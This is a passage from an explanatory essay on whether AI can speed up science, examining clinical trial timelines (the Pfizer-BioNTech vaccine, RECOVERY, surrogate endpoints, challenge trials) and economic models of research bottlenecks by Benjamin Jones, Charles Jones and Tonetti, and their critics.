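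The record so far also reflects older technology. Insilico had chosen rentosertib's structure by mid-2021, and AI has improved a lot since then. If drugs designed with 2026 models are much more likely to work, phase 3 results will not show it until the 2030s.

No matter how well a drug works, its trials must be large enough to reveal uncommon side effects. If 160 people take rentosertib in phase 3, a side effect that affects one patient in 100 has an 80% chance of appearing at least once. For a side effect that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 15%.

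## The COVID-19 trials: how fast testing in people can go

Rentosertib is likely to spend seven to nine years in human testing and review. By contrast, in 2020 a Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech went from first design to authorisation in eleven months. The British RECOVERY trial found a life-saving treatment less than 90 days after enrolling its first patient. Both efforts used ordinary randomised comparisons, so they help separate the delays that institutions cause from the time that diseases and drugs take to act.

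### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

BioNTech began work as soon as Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. The review *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* gives the date when human testing started.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January | BioNTech starts work on the vaccine |
| 29 April | A combined phase 1/2/3 study begins |
| 27 July | The large final part of the study starts enrolling |
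| 14 November | Cut-off for the main analysis, with 170 cases |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises emergency use in the United States |

The companies randomly assigned 43,548 people at 152 sites to receive two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, 21 days apart. They counted a case when someone had symptoms and a positive test at least a week after the second injection. The placebo group had 162 cases and the vaccine group had eight. Both groups had about the same total observation time, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (95% interval 90.3 to 97.6%).

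Much of the speed came from starting each step before the previous one had finished. A company normally completes one phase, analyses it and decides whether to pay for the next. Here a single study covered all three phases, and its large part began only three months after the first. Starting early risked losing more money if the vaccine failed, but governments had removed much of that risk. In July the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorisation.

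### Waiting for cases

The vaccine trial was *event-driven*, which means that researchers wait for a certain number of events, here cases of Covid-19, before they compare the groups. Rearranging the formula for cases in a cohort gives the approximate wait, T, for a trial that has N participants and needs E events, if r is the yearly rate of events per person, averaged over both groups:

T = E/(N × r).

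The placebo group had 7.3 cases per 100 people per year. The table shows how long a trial of 40,000 people would take to reach 170 cases at this rate and at two lower ones, if half of them receive a vaccine that is 95% effective.

| Yearly cases per 100 unvaccinated people | Yearly cases in the trial | Wait for 170 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 (the rate in 2020) | 1,530 | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 210 | 10 months |
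| 0.2 | 42 | 4 years |

The vaccine and the number of volunteers are the same in every row. At the lowest infection rate, it would have taken four years to show that the vaccine worked.

A capacity limit causes this part of the wait, and the companies eased that limit by raising planned enrolment from 30,000 to 44,000 people, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. By the formula, this increase cuts the wait by about a third.

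Other parts of the wait were duration limits. Cases counted only from 28 days after a person's first injection, because the doses were three weeks apart and protection needed another week to develop. An application for emergency use also required a median of two months of safety data after the second dose.

The companies needed far fewer than 170 cases to show that the vaccine worked. Their criterion for success was strong evidence that it prevented more than 30% of cases. If a vaccine is 95% effective, a trial with 20 cases has about a 98% chance of providing that evidence at the usual statistical threshold. Among 40,000 people who had received all their doses of vaccine or placebo, 20 cases would have occurred in five days. By then, the safety requirement limited the trial's speed more than the number of cases did.

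The trial could still miss rare or late side effects. With about 19,000 people in each group, it had roughly an 83% chance of showing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000, but only if the effect appeared within a few months. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that authorisation also made a long blinded comparison impossible, because people in the placebo group would then get the vaccine too.

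### RECOVERY

RECOVERY tested treatments for people already in hospital with Covid-19. One of its investigators told The BMJ that the team wrote the protocol on a Tuesday, submitted it for ethical approval that Friday and enrolled the first patient nine days after writing it. Martin Landray, who led the trial with Peter Horby at the University of Oxford, says in Pharmaceutical Technology that this usually takes at least nine months. His colleague Richard Haynes says in *Which drugs work*, published in The Biomedical Scientist, that 12 to 18 months is normal.

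The team kept the work for hospitals to a minimum. Forge Press' *Godspeed* describes a 20-page protocol, a two-page consent form and a one-page form for doctors to complete at the bedside. Staff completed a single online follow-up form for each patient, and National Health Service (NHS) records supplied much of the remaining data. The first drugs were already in use for other diseases, so RECOVERY could skip the early safety trials that a new molecule needs. It opened on 19 March 2020, and 132 hospitals had joined by 3 April.

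One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Many treatment guidelines advised against steroids for Covid-19, while Chinese guidelines recommended them in severe cases. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who received only usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The benefit was largest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. The drug did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them.

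The team stopped enrolling patients in the dexamethasone arm on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June, 98 days after writing the protocol. Of those 98 days, 28 were needed to follow a patient to the main outcome. A normal trial would not yet have enrolled its first patient by then. Gavi's *The inside story of Recovery* says the finding may have saved a million lives worldwide in nine months.

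RECOVERY could have been even faster. In *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, Knowlson and Torgerson (2020) estimate that the trial enrolled about 15% of eligible patients, with rates at individual hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. They calculate that if hospitals had enrolled half of their eligible patients, the trial would have reached its full size by 1 April and could have reported on 9 April, saving about 2,880 more lives in Britain.

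That date is too early, however, because the first patient did not reach 28 days until 16 April, and patients who joined on 1 April would have reached it on 29 April. Better recruitment could probably have brought the result forward by about six weeks instead of ten. By early May the worst of Britain's first wave had passed, so the estimate of lives saved is too high. Six weeks is still a large gain, and hospitals could have achieved it without any new science.

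### Why most diseases are slower

Covid-19 was unusually quick to study because it was spreading fast and most patients recovered or died within weeks. It also took priority over other research. In March 2020 Britain's National Institute for Health Research paused the start of most other new studies in the NHS so that its staff could work on Covid-19. Part of RECOVERY's capacity therefore came from other trials, and a country cannot give every trial priority over the rest.

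Trials for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women, are at the slow extreme. They have to show that a new drug prevents fractures, but even people at high risk rarely break a bone in any given year. Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that a phase 3 trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

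Enrolling ten times as many people would produce the necessary number of fractures sooner, but enlarging a trial or a cohort does not make a slow effect appear faster. If a drug halves the risk of dementia only after three years of treatment, a six-month trial with a million participants would find no benefit.

### Could better drugs bring trials down to a year?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. When a drug works very well, a small trial can show it and approval is easier. Amodei's example is the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, such as Pfizer and BioNTech's, which by Amodei's count took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two. Amodei suggests that a drug could take about a year from start to finish.

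In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast." Patel then supposed, for the sake of argument, that they would take a year. In a reply, Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more numerous, attributed the one-year figure to Amodei. Teslo argued that AI may raise a trial's chance of success, but that this wouldn't make the trial faster, because recruiting 1,000 patients takes just as long when everyone expects the drug to work.

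Whether that is right depends on what "a better drug" means. For an event-driven trial with two equal groups, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit is about

E = 42/(ln h)²,

where h is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Suppose 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year and a trial enrols 10,000 people.

| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Wait |
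|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 4.7 years |
| 35% | 226 | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 88 | 7 months |

A trial of a drug that prevents half of all fractures could thus show a benefit eight times as fast as a trial of one that prevents a fifth. Similarly, RECOVERY's organisers wanted about 6,000 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%. By the same method, about 760 would have been enough to detect a fall to 10%. Amodei is right that larger effects save time, and Teslo separates success from speed too sharply.

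But drugs can succeed in trials consistently without having large effects. If AI could guarantee that every new bone drug prevented 20% of fractures, every trial would succeed, but each would still take 4.7 years. To shorten trials, AI would have to find drugs that work much better than today's, which is harder than finding drugs that merely pass.

The seven-month figure also assumes that the drug works fully from the first day and that nobody needs longer-term safety data. Under ICH E1, the international guideline for drugs taken for long periods, at least 100 patients should be treated for a full year. The longest trial of such a drug therefore takes at least about a year, not counting recruitment, earlier phases and review.

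Amodei's two months for a vaccine is just about possible. With 10,000 volunteers instead of 44,000, the trial would have recorded 20 cases in about three weeks at the 2020 infection rate. Adding the 28 days before cases count leaves a week or two for enrolment. The safety evidence would have been weaker, since a trial with 5,000 vaccinated people has only about a 39% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Accepting weaker evidence to finish sooner might have been justified in 2020. In *My vaccine crackpottery*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in December 2020 that 10,000 people were dying of Covid-19 on every day of delay. It would not be justified for a vaccine against a rare or mild disease.

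### Do better drugs need more human data first?

Teslo also argues that AI will need much more data from people before it can produce drugs that are nearly certain to work, and that small early trials are the best source of that data. Current models learn mostly from data on animals and on cells in dishes. If human data are what AI lacks, doctors will have to run many more trials before AI can make trials a formality.

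The early history of CAR-T cancer therapy supports this. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, published by Asimov Press, describes how the first versions killed cancer cells well in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. Researchers ran trials, usually with fewer than ten people, and measured how many of the engineered immune cells remained in the blood. The cells entered the body and recognised the cancer, but soon disappeared. Adding a second activation signal fixed this. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months, which surprised their designers.

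Immunologists had known for decades that these cells need a second signal to keep working, so an AI that had read all of immunology might have proposed the fix before the first version failed. That might have saved a round of trials, though the AI could not have predicted how well the fix would work. A reader commenting at Asimov Press goes further, arguing that an AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do and might invent faster tests, such as organs grown in a laboratory. Researchers would first have to show that such tests predict what happens in patients.

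For phase 3 trials, Teslo's best evidence is again osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so companies can select drugs well. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases. Yet good predictions have not been enough to attract companies, and only two candidates are in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost of proving a benefit. Cheap older drugs probably also discourage investors, because a new one has to be clearly better to sell.

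Amodei and Teslo agree on more than the exchange suggests, and both want regulators to change how they work. Amodei told Patel that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval process can handle, and that the pipeline "will get jammed up."

### Surrogate endpoints

The most direct way to shorten a long trial is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that predicts the outcome of interest and can be taken sooner. If bone density reliably predicts fractures, a trial can measure density after a year or two instead of waiting for fractures among thousands of people. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found companies invested 112% more in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by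 7 to 23%.

Surrogates can fail badly, though. In a Mayo Clinic trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's lower spines by 35% over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere. The new bone was denser but weaker. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Of about 750 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of similar size.

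A surrogate is therefore safest to rely on when it lies on the main path by which a drug helps, and when trials of several different drugs have shown that improving it also improves patients' lives. The amount of HIV in the blood meets both conditions well, and regulators have long approved HIV drugs based on it. AI may find better surrogates in old trial data, but checking them still requires trials that ran long enough to record the real outcome.

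Much of the delay in accepting surrogates is institutional. According to Teslo, the effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, largely because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. Once regulators accept a surrogate, any company can use it, so each has an incentive to let others pay for it.

### Shared trials and simulated patients

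RECOVERY was a *platform trial*, which tests several treatments within one permanent organisation and adds or drops them as results arrive. The treatments share a control group. James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* explains that the organisers made this group twice as large as each treatment group to improve every comparison. Testing four drugs with 2,000 patients on each and 4,000 shared controls takes 12,000 patients, while four separate trials with the same statistical power would need about 21,000.

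The platform also avoids repeating the start-up work. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists ten other treatments the platform had already evaluated, including hydroxychloroquine, which did not help. Platform trials mainly increase capacity, since each patient still needs 28 days of follow-up, but they can also remove months of preparation for every drug after the first. Similar trials exist for breast cancer, so the design does not depend on an emergency. It does need companies willing to share control groups with competitors.

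Simulated controls would also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would have done without the drug. Statisticians can use these predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients, while keeping a real control group. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs about 25% fewer patients. The European Medicines Agency endorsed one such method in 2022. The RECOVERY team made a simpler adjustment, for age alone, after chance made the dexamethasone group 1.1 years older on average than the control group.

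Replacing the entire control group with a model's predictions would reduce the number of patients needed by far more, but the result would then depend on the model being right. If a model had predicted that 23% of RECOVERY's patients would die with usual care, when the true figure was 25.7%, dexamethasone would have appeared useless. At the start of a new disease there is also little data to train the model on. Replacing the whole control group therefore makes most sense when the drug's effect is much larger than any plausible error in the model, as with a drug that cures an otherwise always fatal disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues more broadly that no prediction is itself evidence that a drug will help patients, although it accepts that the FDA cannot force every AI-generated medicine through an old template.

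Both uses of simulation ease the limits on trial capacity, which could matter a great deal for diseases with few patients, but neither shortens the time a treated patient must spend in the trial.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to an infection instead of waiting for them to catch it. In the first Covid-19 challenge study, which began in London in March 2021, 18 of 34 young volunteers became infected. At that rate, about 21 of 40 people given a placebo would become infected, compared with about one of 40 given a vaccine that is 95% effective. A trial with 80 volunteers could therefore show in weeks that a vaccine works, which took tens of thousands of volunteers in 2020, though it would measure protection against infection instead of illness.

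Challenge trials have supported a vaccine's approval. In 2016 the FDA licensed Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine, after a challenge trial in which it prevented 90% of moderate and severe cases among people exposed to cholera ten days after vaccination and 80% among those exposed after three months.

Challenge trials help most where natural infections are rare, as in the bottom row of the vaccine table. They ease a capacity limit because they need fewer people and don't have to wait for natural exposure. They don't shorten the time a vaccine takes to work or an infection takes to develop. A trial in eighty healthy young adults also provides little evidence about rare side effects or protection for frail people in their eighties. Challenge trials also take time to set up. The British government announced the Covid-19 study in October 2020, and by the time the first volunteer was infected, Britain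 had been vaccinating people for three months. The study would have been more useful if a site and an agreed procedure had been ready before the pandemic. The method can't be used for cancer or dementia because nobody can ethically give those diseases to volunteers.

### New rules in the United States, Britain and China

Governments have concentrated on the delays they cause themselves. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for some companies, promising them a decision one to two months after their final application instead of ten to twelve. The faster review can save most of a year for the selected drugs, but only after their trials have finished.

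Britain has tried to reduce the time it takes to set up a trial. The government set a target of 150 days by March 2026, down from about 250. Regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026 write joint review by the regulator and an ethics committee into law. RECOVERY's nine days suggest that 150 is still far from the minimum, although a trial of a new molecule needs more checks than one of a familiar steroid.

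In September 2025 China's drug regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for trials of certain innovative drugs, half the usual 60. That saves about six weeks per trial. It may matter most for small early trials, where companies want to learn from one version of a drug before designing the next.

Teslo would like the United States to copy Australia for these early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most of them and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, the FDA also reviews the plan first. Teslo reports that Australian trials can start dosing about twice as fast, but the figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry. Australia also has more flexible manufacturing rules for small studies. American researchers often have to meet mass-production standards, which can cost millions of dollars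 for a handful of patients.

These reforms remove waiting time without changing how long a drug takes to act. Lower costs and simpler reviews can also let the same budget and staff run more trials. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts the average clinical stage of drug development at 10.5 years. Saving 100 days on the set-up of each of three trials and nine months on the final review would cut that by about a year and a half. Running the phases as one continuous study, as Pfizer and BioNTech did, could save more, but a company would have to commit money to the large trial before it knew the results of the small ones.

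## How much faster research goes when only some of its tasks speed up

In most of the fields covered so far, AI has made some tasks very fast and hardly changed others. A-Lab's software can propose a recipe in moments, but the powders still need hours in a furnace. Economists have modeled how this unevenness affects the overall pace of research. The most useful model here is by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who treats research as a long list of tasks and calculates how much faster it goes when only some of them speed up.

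### Three ways to average two numbers

How much faster research goes depends on how its tasks combine. Suppose a team works at a speed of 1 on each of two equally important tasks, then becomes 100 times as fast, or even infinitely fast, at the second. Its overall speed is some kind of average of the two speeds, and different kinds of average give very different results.

| Average | How to calculate it | Speeds 1 and 100 | Speeds 1 and infinity |
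|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the two and halve | 50.5 | No limit |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the two and take the square root | 10 | No limit |
| Harmonic mean | Divide 2 by the sum of 1/x and 1/y | 1.98 | 2 |

With the arithmetic mean, great speed at one task makes up for slowness at the other. With the harmonic mean, the slow task limits the overall speed, which only doubles even if the other task becomes infinitely fast. Jones (2026), in the talk *AI in Research & Development*, illustrates the difference by noting that a student who gets 98% of exam answers right does very well, because the score adds up the answers, while a rocket with 98% of its parts working may never leave the ground.

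One formula covers all three averages:

average of x and y = [(x^θ + y^θ)/2]^(1/θ).

The average is the arithmetic mean when θ is 1, the harmonic mean when θ is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as θ approaches 0. As θ becomes more negative, the average moves towards the smaller of the two numbers. The same formula earlier described labour and compute in AI research, with θ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. A θ of −1 therefore corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

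### Benjamin Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this kind of average to a whole range of research tasks. Three quantities determine how much AI helps:

- γ is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
- M is how productive the machines are at those tasks.
- θ is the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones takes it to be below zero, which makes every task essential.

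A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. Pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually sets the machines' share at one third.

At θ = −1 the main result is simple. If the tasks that take up a share s of the budget become infinitely productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

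1/(1 − s)².

If s is one third, even infinitely good machines would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25, because people would still do their own tasks at the old speed.

Even that figure overstates AI's contribution, because much of the non-labour budget pays for instruments, buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, s falls to one sixth and the factor falls to 1.44.

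Larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The next table assumes that AI is infinitely productive at every task it does. The middle column, which includes Jones's figures of 4 and 225, assumes that every other machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive too. The last column uses the same formula but keeps instruments, which account for one sixth of the budget, as good as they are today.

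| Human tasks that AI takes over | Instruments improve without limit | Instruments stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No limit | 36 |

The columns differ most where AI is most capable. When people do most of the work, they are the main constraint, so better instruments add little. Once AI has replaced nearly everyone, physical equipment is almost the only remaining constraint.

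Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. At θ = −1, with all machines improving, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make that speedup possible. If it took over 80%, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as now. If instruments stayed the same, AI would have to take over about 78% of the human tasks, even if its productivity were unlimited. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold gain in any field where computers cannot do more than half of the human tasks.

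A much smaller speed-up would still matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, an increase of 44%, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times today's instead of 15 times. However, Jones's multiples describe the initial jump, and part of the boost would fade if each discovery made the next one harder to find.

### Amdahl's law and the money that AI saves

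Computer engineers have a similar rule, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a program spends a fraction p of its running time on steps that become k times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − p) + p/k].

Amdahl's law is a weighted harmonic mean, so it also corresponds to θ = −1. Yet if a third of the program becomes instant, the law gives a speed-up of only 1.5, compared with Jones's 2.25. Jones's figure is higher because once a third of the tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend their share of the budget on the remaining two thirds. Each remaining task then gets 1.5 times as much money, which raises the overall speed-up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the money were not reallocated, every factor in the table above would fall to its square root, and the 36 in the bottom row would become 6.

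Jones's model already assumes that spending moves towards the bottleneck, and this shift accounts for a large part of the gain. How realistic this is depends on the kind of limit. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can buy another furnace, but spending cannot remove a duration limit. The twelve-year project from the opening section would still take nine years if its experiments could not be shortened, as Amdahl's law predicts.

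Jones also assumes that a laboratory can buy more of anything at today's prices. This is reasonable for one laboratory but often wrong for a whole field. If every astronomer saved money on data analysis, they could not all spend it on extra time on the James Webb Space Telescope, because no more hours are available. The extra demand would only raise the price or lengthen the queue.

Another problem is that the model weights tasks by cost. William Beal's buried seeds cost almost nothing while they lie in the ground, so a calculation based on spending would give them almost no weight, even though they determine when the experiment ends. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the wait for a cohort study's members to grow old. In such cases, a task's share of the time is a better guide than its share of the budget. The model also omits Trammell's limits on how many steps can run in parallel.

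### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Small changes in θ make a large difference to the ceiling. With instruments unchanged and AI doing all the human work, the ceiling is 36 at θ = −1, 216 at θ = −0.5 and about 13 at θ = −2.3.

The main evidence for a value near −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ for each of hundreds of fields of science and invention from how teams' results depended on their members. They found that θ was below zero across the fields and about −1 in the typical one, which means a team's results tended to be closer to the level of its weaker members than a simple average would suggest.

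This is good evidence that teammates depend on one another, but only indirect evidence about AI and instruments. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people and not machines, and argues that the same principles apply, but they may not. Two chemists can cover for each other in ways that a chemist and an X-ray source cannot, which would make the bottleneck between desk work and instruments stronger than the one between people. But a good enough simulation can sometimes replace a measurement, which would make it weaker. The model also extrapolates a long way, using modest differences in researchers' ability to predict what happens when one input becomes infinitely productive. Finally, weaker researchers may join teams that were already working on less promising problems, in which case the estimate would partly reflect the choice of problem.

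Jones also argues from history that a large improvement in one research task need not speed up a whole field by nearly as much. A computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not visibly sped up by anything like that factor. Telescopes and microscopes far surpass the human eye, but astronomers still do not know what dark matter is. AlphaFold is another example, since experimenters deposited protein structures at about the same rate before and after its release.

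These examples make it hard to believe that θ is well above zero. They are weaker evidence of its exact value, because nobody knows how fast economics would have advanced without computers. The problems may also have become harder while the tools improved. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites an estimate that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If problems did become harder, better tools could have contributed a lot even where the pace of progress stayed constant.

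Researchers could measure θ directly. Jones suggests breaking a research project into tasks, changing how well a team does some of them, and recording the effect on the final result. PaperBench, a test of AI models, already divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. A robotic laboratory could run a physical version by keeping the same furnaces and varying only the quality of the software that proposes recipes. Until someone does this in several fields, −1 is a reasonable working value for θ, but the ceilings calculated from it are rough.

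### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research raises living standards only when other people use its results. Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks limit research and slow sectors limit the economy. If AI greatly improves software but does little for construction or nursing, those sectors still hold back the economy as a whole.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, estimates how strong these effects have been in the United States. Their model resembles Benjamin Jones's. Output requires many tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3. They base the elasticity mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. They also point out that the share of business income going to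 computing equipment has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, even though chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that firms use far more of it while spending a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if more computing cannot replace the other things a firm needs.

No statistics show what share of tasks machines did in each past decade, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. The two economists averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

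They combine these figures with official data and find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept upgrading the machines they had, the economy would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Improving the machines for a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping, which is also Benjamin Jones's point about breadth.

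Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. This will show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct, so it would also help to have historians check a sample of the tasks.

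### Growth of 2.5% or an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the future. In a preliminary exercise, they suppose that machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, and find that output rises by less than a fifth. This estimate is low because it assumes that the workers and machines in other tasks stay where they were.

The full simulation lets automation produce new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. It has two main versions:

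- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The figures changed between drafts. The February draft put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). In May, Charles Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) raised growth in the fast version to 13% a year by 2040.

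The long-run result is more fragile than the two versions suggest. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)]/3%,

where x is the yearly rate of automation, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is 0.98. If x were 2%, it would be 1.12. An error of 0.3 percentage points in ChatGPT's estimate could therefore turn a stable future into an explosive one, though the next few decades would probably look similar either way.

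The simulation also reveals little about differences between sciences. It assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as the production of every other good, as in the "lab equipment" version of Romer's model, so mathematics and drug trials speed up together.

### What the critics want to change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper's model as an account of past growth but doubts it is a good guide to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the tasks holding them back, because improving those is most valuable.

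The claim that directed research can make a slow task faster is stronger than the claim that moving money can buy more of it. DNA sequencing is an encouraging example, because demand for it was strong and its price has fallen steeply since 2001. But strong incentives have not always been enough. For decades, drug companies have had strong reasons to make clinical trials cheaper, yet the cost of a new drug kept rising. Directed research probably works best when equipment limits capacity, and least well when the disease itself causes the delay.

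Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which companies could multiply much faster than people, as a separate input to the model. The model's main constraint is the slow growth of human labour, and digital workers would remove it for tasks done on a computer. They would help less with a task like sitting with a trial patient, unless AI made the nurse more productive, which Coey says the model also leaves out. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI specifically, because it treats all ideas as one stock. Coey admits that these additions are much easier to propose than to build into a model.

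The blog Bayesian Investor makes a more radical objection. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of the decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. In this view, the elasticity of substitution would then hardly matter, because human labour would no longer be the weak link.

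The forecast for robots is much more optimistic than the evidence from robotic laboratories, where A-Lab still needs a graduate student on call at night. But the disagreement is about dates, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model also becomes explosive once machines can do everything. The claim about elasticity is harder to accept for research. The blogger expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030, and if those inputs are essential, the elasticity matters for them just as it did for labour. A laboratory staffed entirely by robots would still need beam time, and a drug trial would still need patients. This case is the bottom row in the table of Benjamin Jones's results, where the limit is 36 if the instruments don't improve and there is no limit if they do. Robots that can build instruments would move a field towards the result with no limit.

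Some economists think the main obstacle lies outside research. An Economic Innovation Group essay describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American companies for more than four decades. They found that companies get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that having ideas still helps a company grow. But the growth common to all companies, whatever their ideas, slowed. The essay suggests that new methods may be spreading more slowly from leading companies to the rest. If so, many more discoveries could raise living standards less than either Jones expects, even if laboratories had no bottlenecks.

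### Choosing better tests

The models so far treat desk work and experiments as separate ingredients, although better desk work can also raise the hit rate of the experiments. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter that shares the title *AI in Science* with the Innovation Growth Lab's AlphaFold study, build their model around this effect. They write the productivity of science as a product of four terms:

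ω = α × β × γ × δ.

Here α measures how well a team finds questions and β how well it finds ideas. The hit rate is γ (unrelated to Benjamin Jones's γ), and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

Because the terms multiply, doubling γ doubles research output, just as a better hit rate did for the robotic laboratories. But in the weak-link models, better design is one task among many, and its benefit soon runs out.

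The harmonic mean is a fair description for tasks like purifying a protein, which has to be done before anyone can test a molecule on it, however well the molecule is chosen. Multiplication fits better for choosing the molecule, at least until nearly every test succeeds.

Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help most where a search meets three conditions, which they take from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: there are too many possible designs to try them all, the goal is clear, and there is enough real or simulated data to train a model. Protein folding met all three. Finding a drug that helps people with a poorly understood disease meets the first but usually fails the third, because so few candidates have reached patients.

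In an earlier version of the model, the AI ranks all the candidates and the team tests them in order until the next test is no longer worth its cost. If a test costs $1 million and a success is worth $200 million, the team should continue as long as the next candidate has more than a 0.5% chance of working. If even the best candidate has only a 0.3% chance, the search isn't worth starting. It becomes worthwhile if AI can identify a few dozen candidates with a 2% chance each. Better predictions can therefore reduce the number of tests in one project while making new projects worth starting, so a laboratory that gets better at choosing experiments may want more instrument time.

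## Whether AI could need fewer experiments or build more laboratories

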